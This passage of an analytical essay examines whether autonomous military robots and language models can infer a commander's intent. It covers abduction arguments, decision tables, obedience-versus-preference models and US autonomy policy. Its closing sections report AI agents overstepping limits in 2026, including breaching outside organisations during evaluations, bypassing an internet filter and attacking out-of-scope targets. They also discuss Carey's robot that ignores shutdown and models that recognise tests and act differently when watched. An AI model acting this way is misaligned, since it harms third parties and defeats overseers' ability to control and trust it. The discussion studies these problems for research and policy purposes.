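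Researchers could give some groups the commander's earlier orders and others none, to measure how much induction from past behaviour helps. They could measure the effect of personal acquaintance by comparing subordinates who had served under the commander with those who had not. In another condition, everyone could have a working radio and ask a limited number of questions. This would show whether a machine asks about the missing purpose or uses up its questions on details that would not change its actions.

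The officers' records would be the weakest part of this design. Implicit intent is largely what commanders don't think to mention, so a purpose written down in advance may leave out what the ford would have brought to mind. Researchers could interview each officer after the test about any response that matched the record but seemed wrong, or departed from it but seemed right. They would have to report those cases separately, because an officer who has seen a good answer may come to believe they wanted it all along.

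## Is abduction beyond machines in principle?

Better models may score higher on tests, but several military scholars argue that they still won't be able to infer a commander's intent, because command depends on abduction and machine learning can do only induction. If they are right, the robots at the bridge could not infer the purpose of their current order even if engineers gave them much faster computers and every order their commander had ever written.

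### The argument from logic

Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We’ll never have a model of an AI major-general*, put the argument in its most direct form. Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen, who were both at the University of Leicester, reason as follows:

1. War demands decisions that rest on abductive logic.
2. Machine learning relies on inductive logic.
3. The two kinds of logic are not interchangeable.
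4. So more data or computing power will not overcome AI's limited usefulness in command, whether tactical or strategic.

The second premise is about machine learning, so the argument does not rule out a machine that works in some other way. Hunter and Bowen cite the philosopher Igor Douven's entry on abduction in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. Douven mainly uses the word to mean inference to the best explanation.

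In a note, Hunter and Bowen identify a different problem, undecidability, as the biggest hurdle. A type of question is undecidable if no program can answer every question of that type correctly. They cite Alex Churchill and colleagues, who proved that the card game Magic: The Gathering is Turing complete, which means that players can arrange the cards so that the game carries out any computation a computer could. Working out who will win can then be as hard as working out whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no program can do in every case.

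War is no simpler than a card game, but the limit in this proof applies to people too. They can't work out the winner of every possible game of Magic, yet many of them play it well. The robots likewise need only a good answer about one bridge, rather than a method that works for every conceivable order.

### Larson's case

Hunter and Bowen credit Erik Larson's book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) with inspiring their article. According to TechTalks' *Abductive inference*, Larson, a philosopher and programmer, thinks that people explain an observation by guessing which hypotheses are plausible "out of a background of effectively infinite possibilities". On this view, abduction is much of what we call common sense, because it directs our attention to the few facts that matter.

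Larson regards the abductive logic programs of the 1980s and 1990s as flawed and says researchers later abandoned them. "Abandoned" is too strong, since Schmidt and colleagues were still analysing logic-based abduction in 2025. But Larson could fairly answer that these programs build explanations only from assumptions a programmer has allowed.

A sympathetic review, Mind Matters' *Why Computers Will Likely Never Perform Abductive Inferences* (2021), adds that somebody must painstakingly program whatever a computer "knows". This was a serious problem for the older systems, but it is a weaker objection to language models, which learn a great deal from text without hand-coding.

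Larson treats it as unknown whether future research will supply the theory that AI lacks, which is a much weaker position than the claim that machines can never reason abductively. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) draws a similar distinction in response to Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Landgrebe and Smith argue that machines with general intelligence are impossible because nobody can perfectly model the human brain and nervous system. Rapaport replies that they have shown only a practical impossibility, given today's mathematics, and have neither shown a logical one nor ruled out other kinds of theory.

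### Boyd's orientation

In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), James Johnson reaches a similar conclusion without relying on Peirce's three kinds of inference. He starts from the American military theorist John Boyd, who described decision-making as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Johnson thinks orientation is the most important part, though many readers take the point of the loop to be speed. Orientation is the set of images and impressions through which a person makes sense of what they observe. According to Boyd, a person's genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experiences and present circumstances all shape it.

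Johnson argues that command in new and uncertain situations takes far more than "copious, cheap datasets and inductive machine logic". It also depends on commanders' intentions, the rules of engagement and moral leadership, which he considers intrinsically human.

Orientation is a good name for what the robots lack. They can observe that the river has fallen, but without a purpose they can't determine what the fall means for their task. Orientation also has much in common with Pigeau and McCann's implicit intent. But Johnson needs to show that only a person can have it, and machines can have some of Boyd's ingredients of orientation. A machine can store previous experiences, take in new information, and learn a good deal about cultural traditions by reading. It has no genetic heritage, but inferring the purpose of an order may not require one.

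Johnson also acknowledges that critics find Boyd's loop hard to test or falsify, and he defends it as a helpful analogy. An analogy may suggest where machines will have trouble, but it can't establish that they will always fail.

His other main source is Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who wrote that in war the will is directed at "an animate object that reacts". Johnson infers that machines cannot predict the outcome of their actions in war. This is a good reason to distrust a machine's predictions of what the enemy will do. It is a weaker objection to a machine inferring its own commander's intent, because the commander wants the robots to serve the purpose of the order.

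### The bounded novelty theorem

Hunter and Bowen wrote mainly about machine learning in general. In a 2025 article for West Point's Modern War Institute, William Barry and Blair Wilcox of the US Army War College applied their argument to generative AI, which includes language models. Barry and Wilcox quote Hunter and Bowen's view that command takes several kinds of inference and "the good judgement to know when to use each one". They argue that generative models learn from existing knowledge and that the models' algorithms will inhibit new recommendations in unforeseen circumstances.

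In support, they cite "Barry's bounded novelty theorem", which they say shows that generative AI is unreliable and inconsistent and uses "deceptive anthropomorphism". The article does not state the theorem, but Barry gave a version of it on The Convergence, a US Army podcast. He said that when a person works with AI, the only truly novel information comes from the person, because the machine's training data is static and closed. He added that the more novel the person's input, the more the machine reduces its quality and novelty.

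Barry said he had tested the theorem with about 240,000 data points and more than 15,000 attempts to falsify it. If he published the methods and results, tests like these could support a general claim about how models behave, but they couldn't establish a theorem. That requires exact definitions and a proof, and Barry does not appear to have published either.

Whether the claim is true depends on what "truly novel" means. If it means something that nobody has written down before, the claim is false, because even a simple program can multiply two 20-digit numbers that nobody has multiplied before. If it means something that owes nothing to earlier inputs, a machine cannot produce it, but perhaps people can't either, since an officer's ideas also draw on training, reading and experience.

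Information theory does have a proved result that resembles Barry's claim. It is called the data processing inequality. Suppose that X influences Y, and that somebody works out Z from Y without any other access to X. Then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

where I(X;Z) is the amount of information that Z carries about X. At the bridge, X is the commander's purpose. Y is everything the robots have to go on, including the order, their sensor readings and whatever they learned beforehand, and Z is their guess. The inequality means that no amount of clever processing can put more information about the purpose into the guess than the evidence contains. But it limits a human subordinate in exactly the same way. A person at the bridge would have an advantage only by having better evidence, such as years of service under this commander, or by making better use of the same evidence.

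Some of what Barry and Wilcox report doesn't fit well with the theorem. They write that generative tools now appear to outperform people in creative functions. Barry said on the podcast that generative AI forgets what it read after 11 or 20 words. Yet the wargames he brought with him ran on GPT-4, and he said that players could ask about the opening moves after about 2,500 words of play. He credits this to his own technique for constraining the model, but the model still had to process those words.

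Gerras and Hill, writing for the War College, argue that military AI is poised to surpass even the most experienced commanders. Barry and Wilcox reply that human intuition is essential in strategy, but allow that Gerras and Hill may be right about the limits of intuition at the operational level and below. A robot team watching a bridge works well below the operational level, so this concession covers it.

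### How a system learns and how it reasons

Hunter and Bowen's second premise is a fair description of training. A machine learning system adjusts itself to fit many examples, and generalising from examples is induction. But the conclusion follows only if the premise also describes what the system does after training, which can be a different kind of reasoning. A child may learn long division inductively, from worked examples, but when the child then divides 952 by 7, the calculation is deductive because each step follows from the rules.

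The language models compared in *Wiring the 'Why'* mostly did well on deduction but were weak at abduction. If inductive training limited them to inductive reasoning, they should have failed at both, so their weakness at abduction needs another explanation.

A critic might answer that the models only imitate deduction by repeating patterns of argument from their training text. That would explain why small changes to a problem sometimes lead them to a wrong answer. But the objection is then about reliability, which comes in degrees and which developers can try to improve. The original argument was meant to show that such improvement could not help.

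Engineers can also build reasoning machines without machine learning. Programmers have been writing restricted forms of abduction into software since the 1980s, from Hobbs and Stickel's system of numerical penalties to the program that proposed explanations for the Army's squad robot. Premise 2 doesn't apply to these programs, and engineers can combine them with a language model.

Barry's more recent work instead concerns "axiomatic" AI, which a team of officers on a course he teaches proposes in War Room (2026), the War College's online journal. The system would use formal logic to retrieve facts from trusted sources, such as doctrine and logistics databases, and would leave the decisions to commanders. It should invent fewer facts than a language model. At the bridge, it could look up the rules of engagement and the speed of a column. It couldn't find the purpose of the order, because the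 commander never entered it in a database and it can't be deduced from the stored facts. The robots have nobody to ask, whereas the officers designed the system for a headquarters where somebody can supply the missing judgement.

### What "abductive" means in the argument

Barry and Wilcox define abductive logic as "deciding in the face of the unknown and unknowable". In Peirce's schema, someone notices a surprising fact and forms a tentative hypothesis that would explain it. Barry and Wilcox's definition requires a decision but no hypothesis. A commander who tosses a coin to choose between two roads in thick fog meets their definition without explaining anything.

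Wilcox and Metcalf repeat the definition and add a third, in which abductive reasoning is the ability to postulate an occurrence with no previous interaction, precedent or experience. Whether the premises are true depends on which definition we use.

| Meaning of "abductive" | Does command need it? | Can machines do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing a hypothesis that would explain an observation | Often | Yes, within limits |
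| Choosing the best of several explanations | Often | Yes, if the list and the probabilities are good enough |
| Deciding in the face of the unknown and unknowable | Yes | They can decide, but nobody can infer the unknowable |
| Postulating something without any precedent or experience | Doubtful | Doubtful, and the same is true of people |

Under either of the first two meanings, command plausibly needs abduction, but machines can do at least some of it. Under the third, command almost certainly needs abduction, because commanders have to act on matters they cannot know. But a machine can also choose an action while uncertain, by weighing how probable each purpose is and how serious a mistake would be. If something is unknowable, a human commander can't find it out either. So the argument seems convincing only if "abduction" changes meaning partway through.

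The fourth meaning sets a standard that Wilcox and Metcalf's own example doesn't meet. The instructor who noticed that Donovan and the students had left out Taiwan drew on experience of earlier classes. A model like GPT-4o also has a great deal of writing about Taiwan and China to learn from. Donovan's failure to identify a familiar subject as relevant is a weakness, but it has little to do with facing something unprecedented.

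Even writers who know the subject well can find the terms hard to tell apart. Wilcox and Metcalf say that the Duke of Wellington defined command as the art of deduction. In the passage they quote, Wellington describes finding out what you don't know from what you do, and calls it "guessing what was at the other side of the hill". Guessing at hidden troops from visible signs is much closer to abduction than to deduction.

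### The difficulty that remains

Critics of military AI can make a better case if they drop the claim about logic. Thinking of a new and relevant hypothesis is harder than choosing from a list, and choosing helps little if the list omits the true one, as it did when the commander's real purpose was to protect the fuel trucks. A language model can easily lengthen the list, but Larson's problem then returns in another form, because the model has to determine without being told that the finishing time of 18:00 might matter and the colour of the trucks probably doesn't.

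*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes why novelty is hard for both main kinds of machine. An engineered model contains the parts of the world that its engineers knew about and considered important, while a learned model represents the world through connections in its training data. Something new may be missing from either.

War also offers few repeated cases. Suppose a river falls far enough to open a ford during one watch in 100. The chance that none of the commander's 20 earlier watches included such a case is 0.99^20, or about 82%. With 200 earlier watches it would still be about 13%, and few commanders leave that many comparable orders. Many other rare events could also upset the plan, and each would need its own examples.

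Systems often fail when conditions differ from those they trained on. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) recall that models which had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. They add that operators can't always tell when a system's performance has dropped. Hunter and Bowen mention a military case, the AI that beat a human F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights in 2020. Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay doubt that the result means much, because the program had adapted so closely to complex threats that a simpler one fooled it.

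The enemy can produce unfamiliar conditions on purpose. If it captured one of the robots, it might discover that the software tends to favour an open ford over a guarded bridge. A few vehicles driving noisily towards the ford could then draw the team away. Human subordinates fall for tricks too, but the enemy could test thousands of tricks on a copy of the software until one worked, which it can't do with a particular lieutenant.

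Probasco and colleagues also point out that some uncertainty is irreducible. After enough tosses of a fair coin, we can be very sure that heads has a probability of 50%, but we are no better at predicting the next toss. They say that where the enemy will move is uncertain in the same way, and conclude that people must still exercise judgement. But irreducible uncertainty doesn't quite support that conclusion, since a person can't predict the next toss either. The case for human judgement has to rest on people making better decisions under the same uncertainty, or on their taking responsibility for the result.

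All of this gives armies good reason to expect mistakes from a machine in a new situation, but it doesn't make a correct inference impossible. Only experiments can show how often machines infer correctly.

### New problems with and without an answer to check

Sun and Saparov's puzzles are about invented creatures, so the models could not have learned facts about them in training. When the newer models proposed hypotheses that explained the observations, they were performing abduction, in Peirce's sense, on new cases. This refutes the claim that a system trained by induction can never perform abduction.

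Each puzzle's author has stated all the observations that matter and decided what kind of fact is missing. The bridge is harder because the robots must pick out the relevant observations themselves, and the missing fact might be of almost any kind.

A program can also check answers to the puzzles by testing whether the proposed facts, together with the known ones, account for every observation. Similarly, a reader or a program can often check the solution to a mathematical problem by going through the proof step by step. Checkable answers make training easier, and they can also help the model while it is working if it can make many guesses and discard the ones that fail.

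Suppose each of a model's guesses has an independent 5% chance of being right. If the model can check its guesses, making 50 gives it a 92% chance of finding the answer, because the chance that all 50 are wrong is about 8%. If it has no way to tell good guesses from bad, it has to pick one of the 50, and its chance of being right is still 5%. Using more computing power to make more guesses therefore helps only if the model can tell which ones are good.

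Hunter and Bowen are therefore partly right that computing power won't solve the problem, but the reason is that the robots lack evidence, not that they use the wrong kind of logic. The robots can check some guesses, as they did by looking for a column at 17:00. But if the commander sends a real column as part of the deception, no such test can distinguish P2 (protecting the bridge) from P3 (deception). Only the right kind of data would help, such as a record of how this commander has staged deceptions before.

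The commander can explain the intent once the radio is working, but the watch may be over by then. Even the commander's answer is less certain than a proof. The commander may have had two purposes, or may never have considered what the team should do if the ford opened. In the second case, the commander had no settled intention about the ford for the robots to infer.

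## When should a machine act on the intent it has inferred?

Robots that cannot determine the commander's purpose must still choose between staying at the bridge until 18:00 and leaving earlier. How sure they need to be before they leave depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

### Weighing the purposes by what is at stake

Suppose headquarters has scored each possible result, with higher scores better for the commander. The scores, like the rest of the example, are invented.

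| Purpose | Stay at the bridge | Move to the ford |
|---|---|---|
| P1 (warning) | -5 | 10 |
| P2 (protecting the bridge) | 10 | -10 |
| P3 (deception) | 10 | 0 |

Staying under P1 is bad but not disastrous, because the team would still see an enemy who used the bridge. Moving under P2 is the worst result in the table because the column could lose its crossing.

To compare the two actions, the robots multiply each number by the probability of that purpose and add up the results. With the priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, this gives:

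- Staying: 0.6 × (-5) + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.0
- Moving: 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × (-10) + 0.1 × 0 = 3.0

So at first the robots should move. After they see the fuel trucks, P2 becomes the most probable purpose. Staying is then worth 6.9 and moving -5.2, so they should stay.

The robots did not need to be certain of P1 before moving. As long as P2 is three times as probable as P3, as in the priors, moving is better once the probability of P1 passes about 0.54. That threshold depends on the stakes. If an unseen crossing would let the enemy surround a whole division, staying when P1 is true might be worth -100 instead of -5. The robots should then leave for the ford even after seeing the trucks, when P1 has only about one chance in five. No single level of accuracy is therefore enough for a machine to act on its inferences in every situation.

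Even on the priors, a very cautious commander might prefer staying, because its worst case is -5, against -10 for the other action. But choosing by worst case ignores probability, so the robots would stay even if they were 99% sure of P1.

### What an answer from the commander is worth

If the radio worked, the robots could ask what the purpose was. Once they knew it for certain, they could choose the best action for that purpose, which is worth 10 whichever of the three it is. The answer is therefore worth 10 minus the value of the best action they could choose without it.

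| What the robots have seen | Staying | Moving | Value of a certain answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| The fuel trucks | 6.9 | -5.2 | 3.1 |
| The trucks and the column | 9.55 | -9.1 | 0.45 |

Suppose a radio call might give away the team's position, and headquarters rates that risk as a loss of 2. The robots should call at the start and after seeing the trucks, but not after seeing the column. If the column does not appear, an answer is worth a little over 6, so they should call.

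This is a better guide than uncertainty alone. If the robots judged P2 and P3 equally likely, an answer would not help them, because they would stay either way.

Without a radio, the robots can gather evidence instead. After they see the trucks, watching the road until 17:00 is worth about 0.9, compared with 3.1 for an answer that is certain. Even the 0.9 assumes that waiting has no downside, which is false under P1.

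### When the true purpose is missing

These calculations can mislead badly if the commander's real purpose is the fourth, to protect the trucks as a refuelling point. When the drivers dig the trucks in, the probability of P2 rises to 0.93 and the calculated value of an answer falls to about 0.8. That is less than the penalty of 2 for a radio call, so the robots would not ask.

Suppose that under the real purpose, staying is worth -10 and falling back to the trucks is worth 10. An answer would then improve the result by 20. The calculation leaves out this gain because it counts only mistakes among the listed purposes and actions, and falling back to the trucks is not listed.

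Reserving some probability for "something else" would help here too. That probability would have risen to 0.40 after the digging. If staying is worth -10 when the purpose is not on the robots' list, and an answer would reveal an action worth 10, then staying is worth only about 1.5 overall. An answer is then worth about 8.5, so the robots should call. Both assumptions are crude, but more sensible than assuming the list is complete.

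The numbers in the first table may also be wrong. A headquarters that had worked out how bad each mistake would be could easily have stated the purpose too, so the robots would probably have to estimate the numbers from the commander's earlier choices. That estimate would face all the difficulties of inverse reinforcement learning.

### Obeying the order or serving the preference

Smitha Milli and colleagues (2017) studied the more general problem in *Should Robots be Obedient?* In their model, a person gives a robot a series of orders. The person knows what they want but sometimes orders the wrong thing. One robot carries out every order. Another uses the orders to estimate the person's preferences, then does whatever best satisfies that estimate.

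A robot that infers a person's preferences can do better than one that always obeys, but only if the person sometimes makes mistakes. It can then recognize a few bad orders because they stand out against many good ones. Designers can get this advantage only by letting the robot disobey some orders.

The result also assumes that the robot has the right model of what the person might care about. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model left out something important could overrule good orders and do worse than the obedient one. For example, a robot whose model left out deception might treat an order to stand in full view of the enemy as a mistake and take cover. They also found that including irrelevant features was less harmful, because a robot that allows for more possible preferences can make sense of more orders and so obeys more of them.

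They suggest a way to detect this. A robot that has received only a few orders should nearly always find preferences that explain them. If it already calculates that it should disobey, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. Overall, they advise erring on the side of obedience.

The bridge case is different because the commander's order was right when they gave it. So advice to err on the side of obedience doesn't settle whether the robots should obey the words of the order or its purpose. But the warning about incomplete models still fully applies.

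Ryan Carey extended that warning in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). Using the same kind of model, he constructed cases in which a programming error in the list of possible preferences makes a robot wrongly certain of what people want. The robot then has nothing to learn from their orders, so it has no reason to follow them, even an order to shut down.

Andreea Bobu and colleagues (2020) proposed a remedy in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human–Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. When a person pushes the robot arm to correct its movement, the robot estimates how well its best hypothesis explains the push. If that hypothesis explains it poorly, the robot changes its estimate of the person's preferences much less. At the bridge, a similar method could have stopped the digging from raising the robots' confidence in P2, but it would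 not have revealed what the digging meant.

### Saying more in advance, asking early and falling back

Commanders can reduce the need for inference by deciding more beforehand. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), Kate Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directives in which people state how they want doctors to treat them if they can no longer decide for themselves. Devitt's directive would record what a commander authorises an autonomous system to do when nobody can supervise it properly.

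Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, is mainly concerned with responsibility. She argues that people struggle to take responsibility for machines that act too fast to follow, too slowly to hold anyone's attention, or in large numbers at once. She proposes that commanders work through the machine's decisions in simulation before the operation, slowing down the fast ones and speeding up the slow ones. This would give commanders time to consider the decisions and would produce a directive that investigators could examine if something went wrong.

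Watching a bridge is slow work, but a simulation could have shown the commander a whole afternoon in ten minutes. If they had seen the river fall, they would probably have added a sentence about the ford. But somebody would first have had to think of including a falling river in the simulation. Advance care directives have the same weakness, because patients fall ill in ways they didn't foresee and relatives have to guess what they would have wanted. Devitt describes the chapter as a method for developing such agreements, and leaves the specific legal and ethical limits to whoever writes one.

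The team could also ask its questions before it sets off, when asking is easy. Planning software could list possible purposes and search for changes in the situation that would require different actions depending on the purpose. It would flag the ford as worth asking about, but not rain, which changes nothing under any of the three purposes. The commander would answer a few questions instead of writing everything down. As with the simulation, the software could find only changes that its model of the world includes.

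For anything still unsettled, engineers can give the robots a default for when they lose contact, such as carrying on with the last order, stopping, or returning to base. Other people can then plan around it. If headquarters knows that a team that loses contact always stays where it is, headquarters can send somebody else to watch the ford. A team that acts on its own inference may choose a better position, but headquarters no longer knows where it is.

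But no default is safe under every purpose, and returning to base, which sounds cautious, fails under all three. People choosing a default have to judge which mistakes matter most without knowing what will happen.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, requires enough testing to give confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within limits of time, area and other conditions "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If the weapon can't do that, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. Senior officials must check that the design meets this requirement before formal development of most fully autonomous weapons begins, although the department can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

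The directive does not require a weapon to infer anyone's intentions. Designers can satisfy it by having an operator set a time limit and a boundary before launch, and making the weapon stop when it reaches either. The rule would not settle the question at the bridge either, since moving to the ford is not an engagement. But the robots could break the rule by opening fire at the ford if the commander had meant them to fight only at the bridge. The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, so it would not cover a team that carried only cameras and flares.

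Two of the directive's provisions follow the same reasoning as the table of consequences. The standard of testing has to match the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, so a weapon that could do more damage needs stronger evidence. The directive also states that minimising failures does not mean never engaging a target, which recognises that doing nothing can also do harm.

Critics find some of the directive's wording too vague. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that it doesn't make clear what level is appropriate or who decides. *Defining Autonomy*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. On that view, a program that inferred the commander's purpose and used it to select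 targets for armed robots would need the same scrutiny as the robots.

The 2023 edition was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and annual reviews after that. Just Security, a website on law and security policy, described the update as pending in July. No new edition appears to have become public by mid-November. The memorandum did not cancel the 2023 edition, so that edition probably still stands, unless the department has replaced it without announcing it.

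Congress may put part of the directive into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee included the phrase about human judgment in its draft of the annual defence bill. Congress had not passed a final bill by 17 November, and according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), it will have to start again if it doesn't pass one by 3 January 2027.

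Written policy also does little if projects don't follow it closely. In October 2026, the congressional watchdog GAO published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's separate guidelines on responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage. But without monitoring, the department might not notice that a machine regularly misreads its commanders' intent.

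In a June letter to the department, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how it would prevent adversaries from manipulating autonomous weapons into causing friendly fire or civilian harm. A machine that acts on inferred intent gives adversaries another way to do this, because false evidence about its commander's purpose could mislead it even if it identified every vehicle correctly.

### Understanding a limit and disregarding it

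So far, the robots have tried to do what the commander wants. But a machine could infer the intent correctly and still do something else. In 2026, AI agents exceeded their authorised scope in several cases. For intent inference, it matters whether they misunderstood what people wanted or understood the limit and disregarded it.

In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described the attack in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated separately and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scoring program worked. If so, the agents were inferring what would earn a good score rather than what the evaluators wanted to learn. They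 could therefore have carried out the attack without misunderstanding the evaluators' purpose, though this doesn't establish whether each agent recognised that Hugging Face was off limits.

The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A misunderstanding is more plausible in this case. If an evaluation mistakenly lets a model reach real computers, the model may take them for practice targets. It would then be serving the purpose as it understood it, but with a false picture of the situation.

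*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) covers OpenAI's account of a training run in September, in which an agent got past a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot a question. This looks more like disregard, since the agent went round a barrier. But a blocked connection doesn't come with an explanation, and an agent might treat it as a fault to work around, as it would a broken link.

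The UK's AI Security Institute found similar behaviour in simulation. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, tested before release without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates don't establish why the models attacked those targets.

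Testers could investigate why a model crosses a limit by stating the limit and its purpose more plainly in half of the runs. A model that had misunderstood the limit should then cross it much less often, while one that had understood and disregarded it should change little. Better inference of intent would help only the model that had misunderstood.

Mission command makes the distinction harder to teach to a machine, because a good subordinate sometimes deliberately departs from instructions. The subordinate may set aside the order to watch the bridge if it no longer serves the commander's aim, but must not break the rule against firing first, even when doing so would serve that aim better. A machine that learned only to put the purpose before the instructions could set aside both.

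### Better reasoning and a model's awareness of its own situation

A test for disregard works less well on a model that can tell it is being tested. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that research on reasoning makes this more likely, and call the problem the "Reasoning Trap". Rules of inference are the same for every subject, so a model that gets better at reasoning about the world should also get better at reasoning about itself. They describe how each kind of inference could increase a model's awareness of its own situation:

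- **Deduction** lets a model work out consequences, for example that developers may retrain it if it fails a safety test.
- **Induction** lets it notice what tests have in common and how they differ from ordinary use.
- **Abduction** lets it form hypotheses about the training that would explain its own behaviour.

Sahoo and colleagues set out five levels of awareness, from recognising that it is an AI to predicting its own behaviour. At the highest levels, they warn, a model could behave well in tests while pursuing other aims. They also propose that the three kinds of improvement reinforce one another, so that

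increase in awareness ∝ (1 + d)(1 + i)(1 + a) - 1

where d, i and a are the improvements in deduction, induction and abduction, and ∝ means "is proportional to". If all three improve by 10%, the right-hand side is 0.331. If only one improves, by 30%, it is 0.30. The difference is small, and the formula is an assumption that they have not fitted to measurements.

Their case is mainly theoretical. They cite earlier studies as evidence that leading models reliably recognise themselves as AI and are beginning to distinguish tests from ordinary use. They also offer short proofs, but these establish less than the argument needs. A model may apply a valid rule of inference well to medicine and badly to itself, even though the rule is valid for any subject. Researchers have to measure whether training on one subject carries over to the other.

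Sahoo and colleagues also mislabel one of their examples as deduction. Its premises are that systems trained on human feedback produce answers that people prefer, and that "I" produce such answers. The conclusion is that "I" was probably trained on human feedback. This inference has the same form as Peirce's guess about the white beans, so it is abduction. Language models have often done worse at abduction than at deduction, so progress in deduction alone might not take a model as far as Sahoo and colleagues fear.

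Still, the general concern is reasonable. A robot that could infer a commander's purpose from some fuel trucks and a finishing time might also infer, from a ford that opens at a convenient moment, that it is in an exercise. Its good behaviour there would then be weaker evidence of how it would act at a real river. Sahoo and colleagues propose the Mirror Test, a benchmark to track this kind of awareness. Testers could also run the same exercise with and without obvious signs that it is a test, to check whether the robot keeps to its limits equally often in both.
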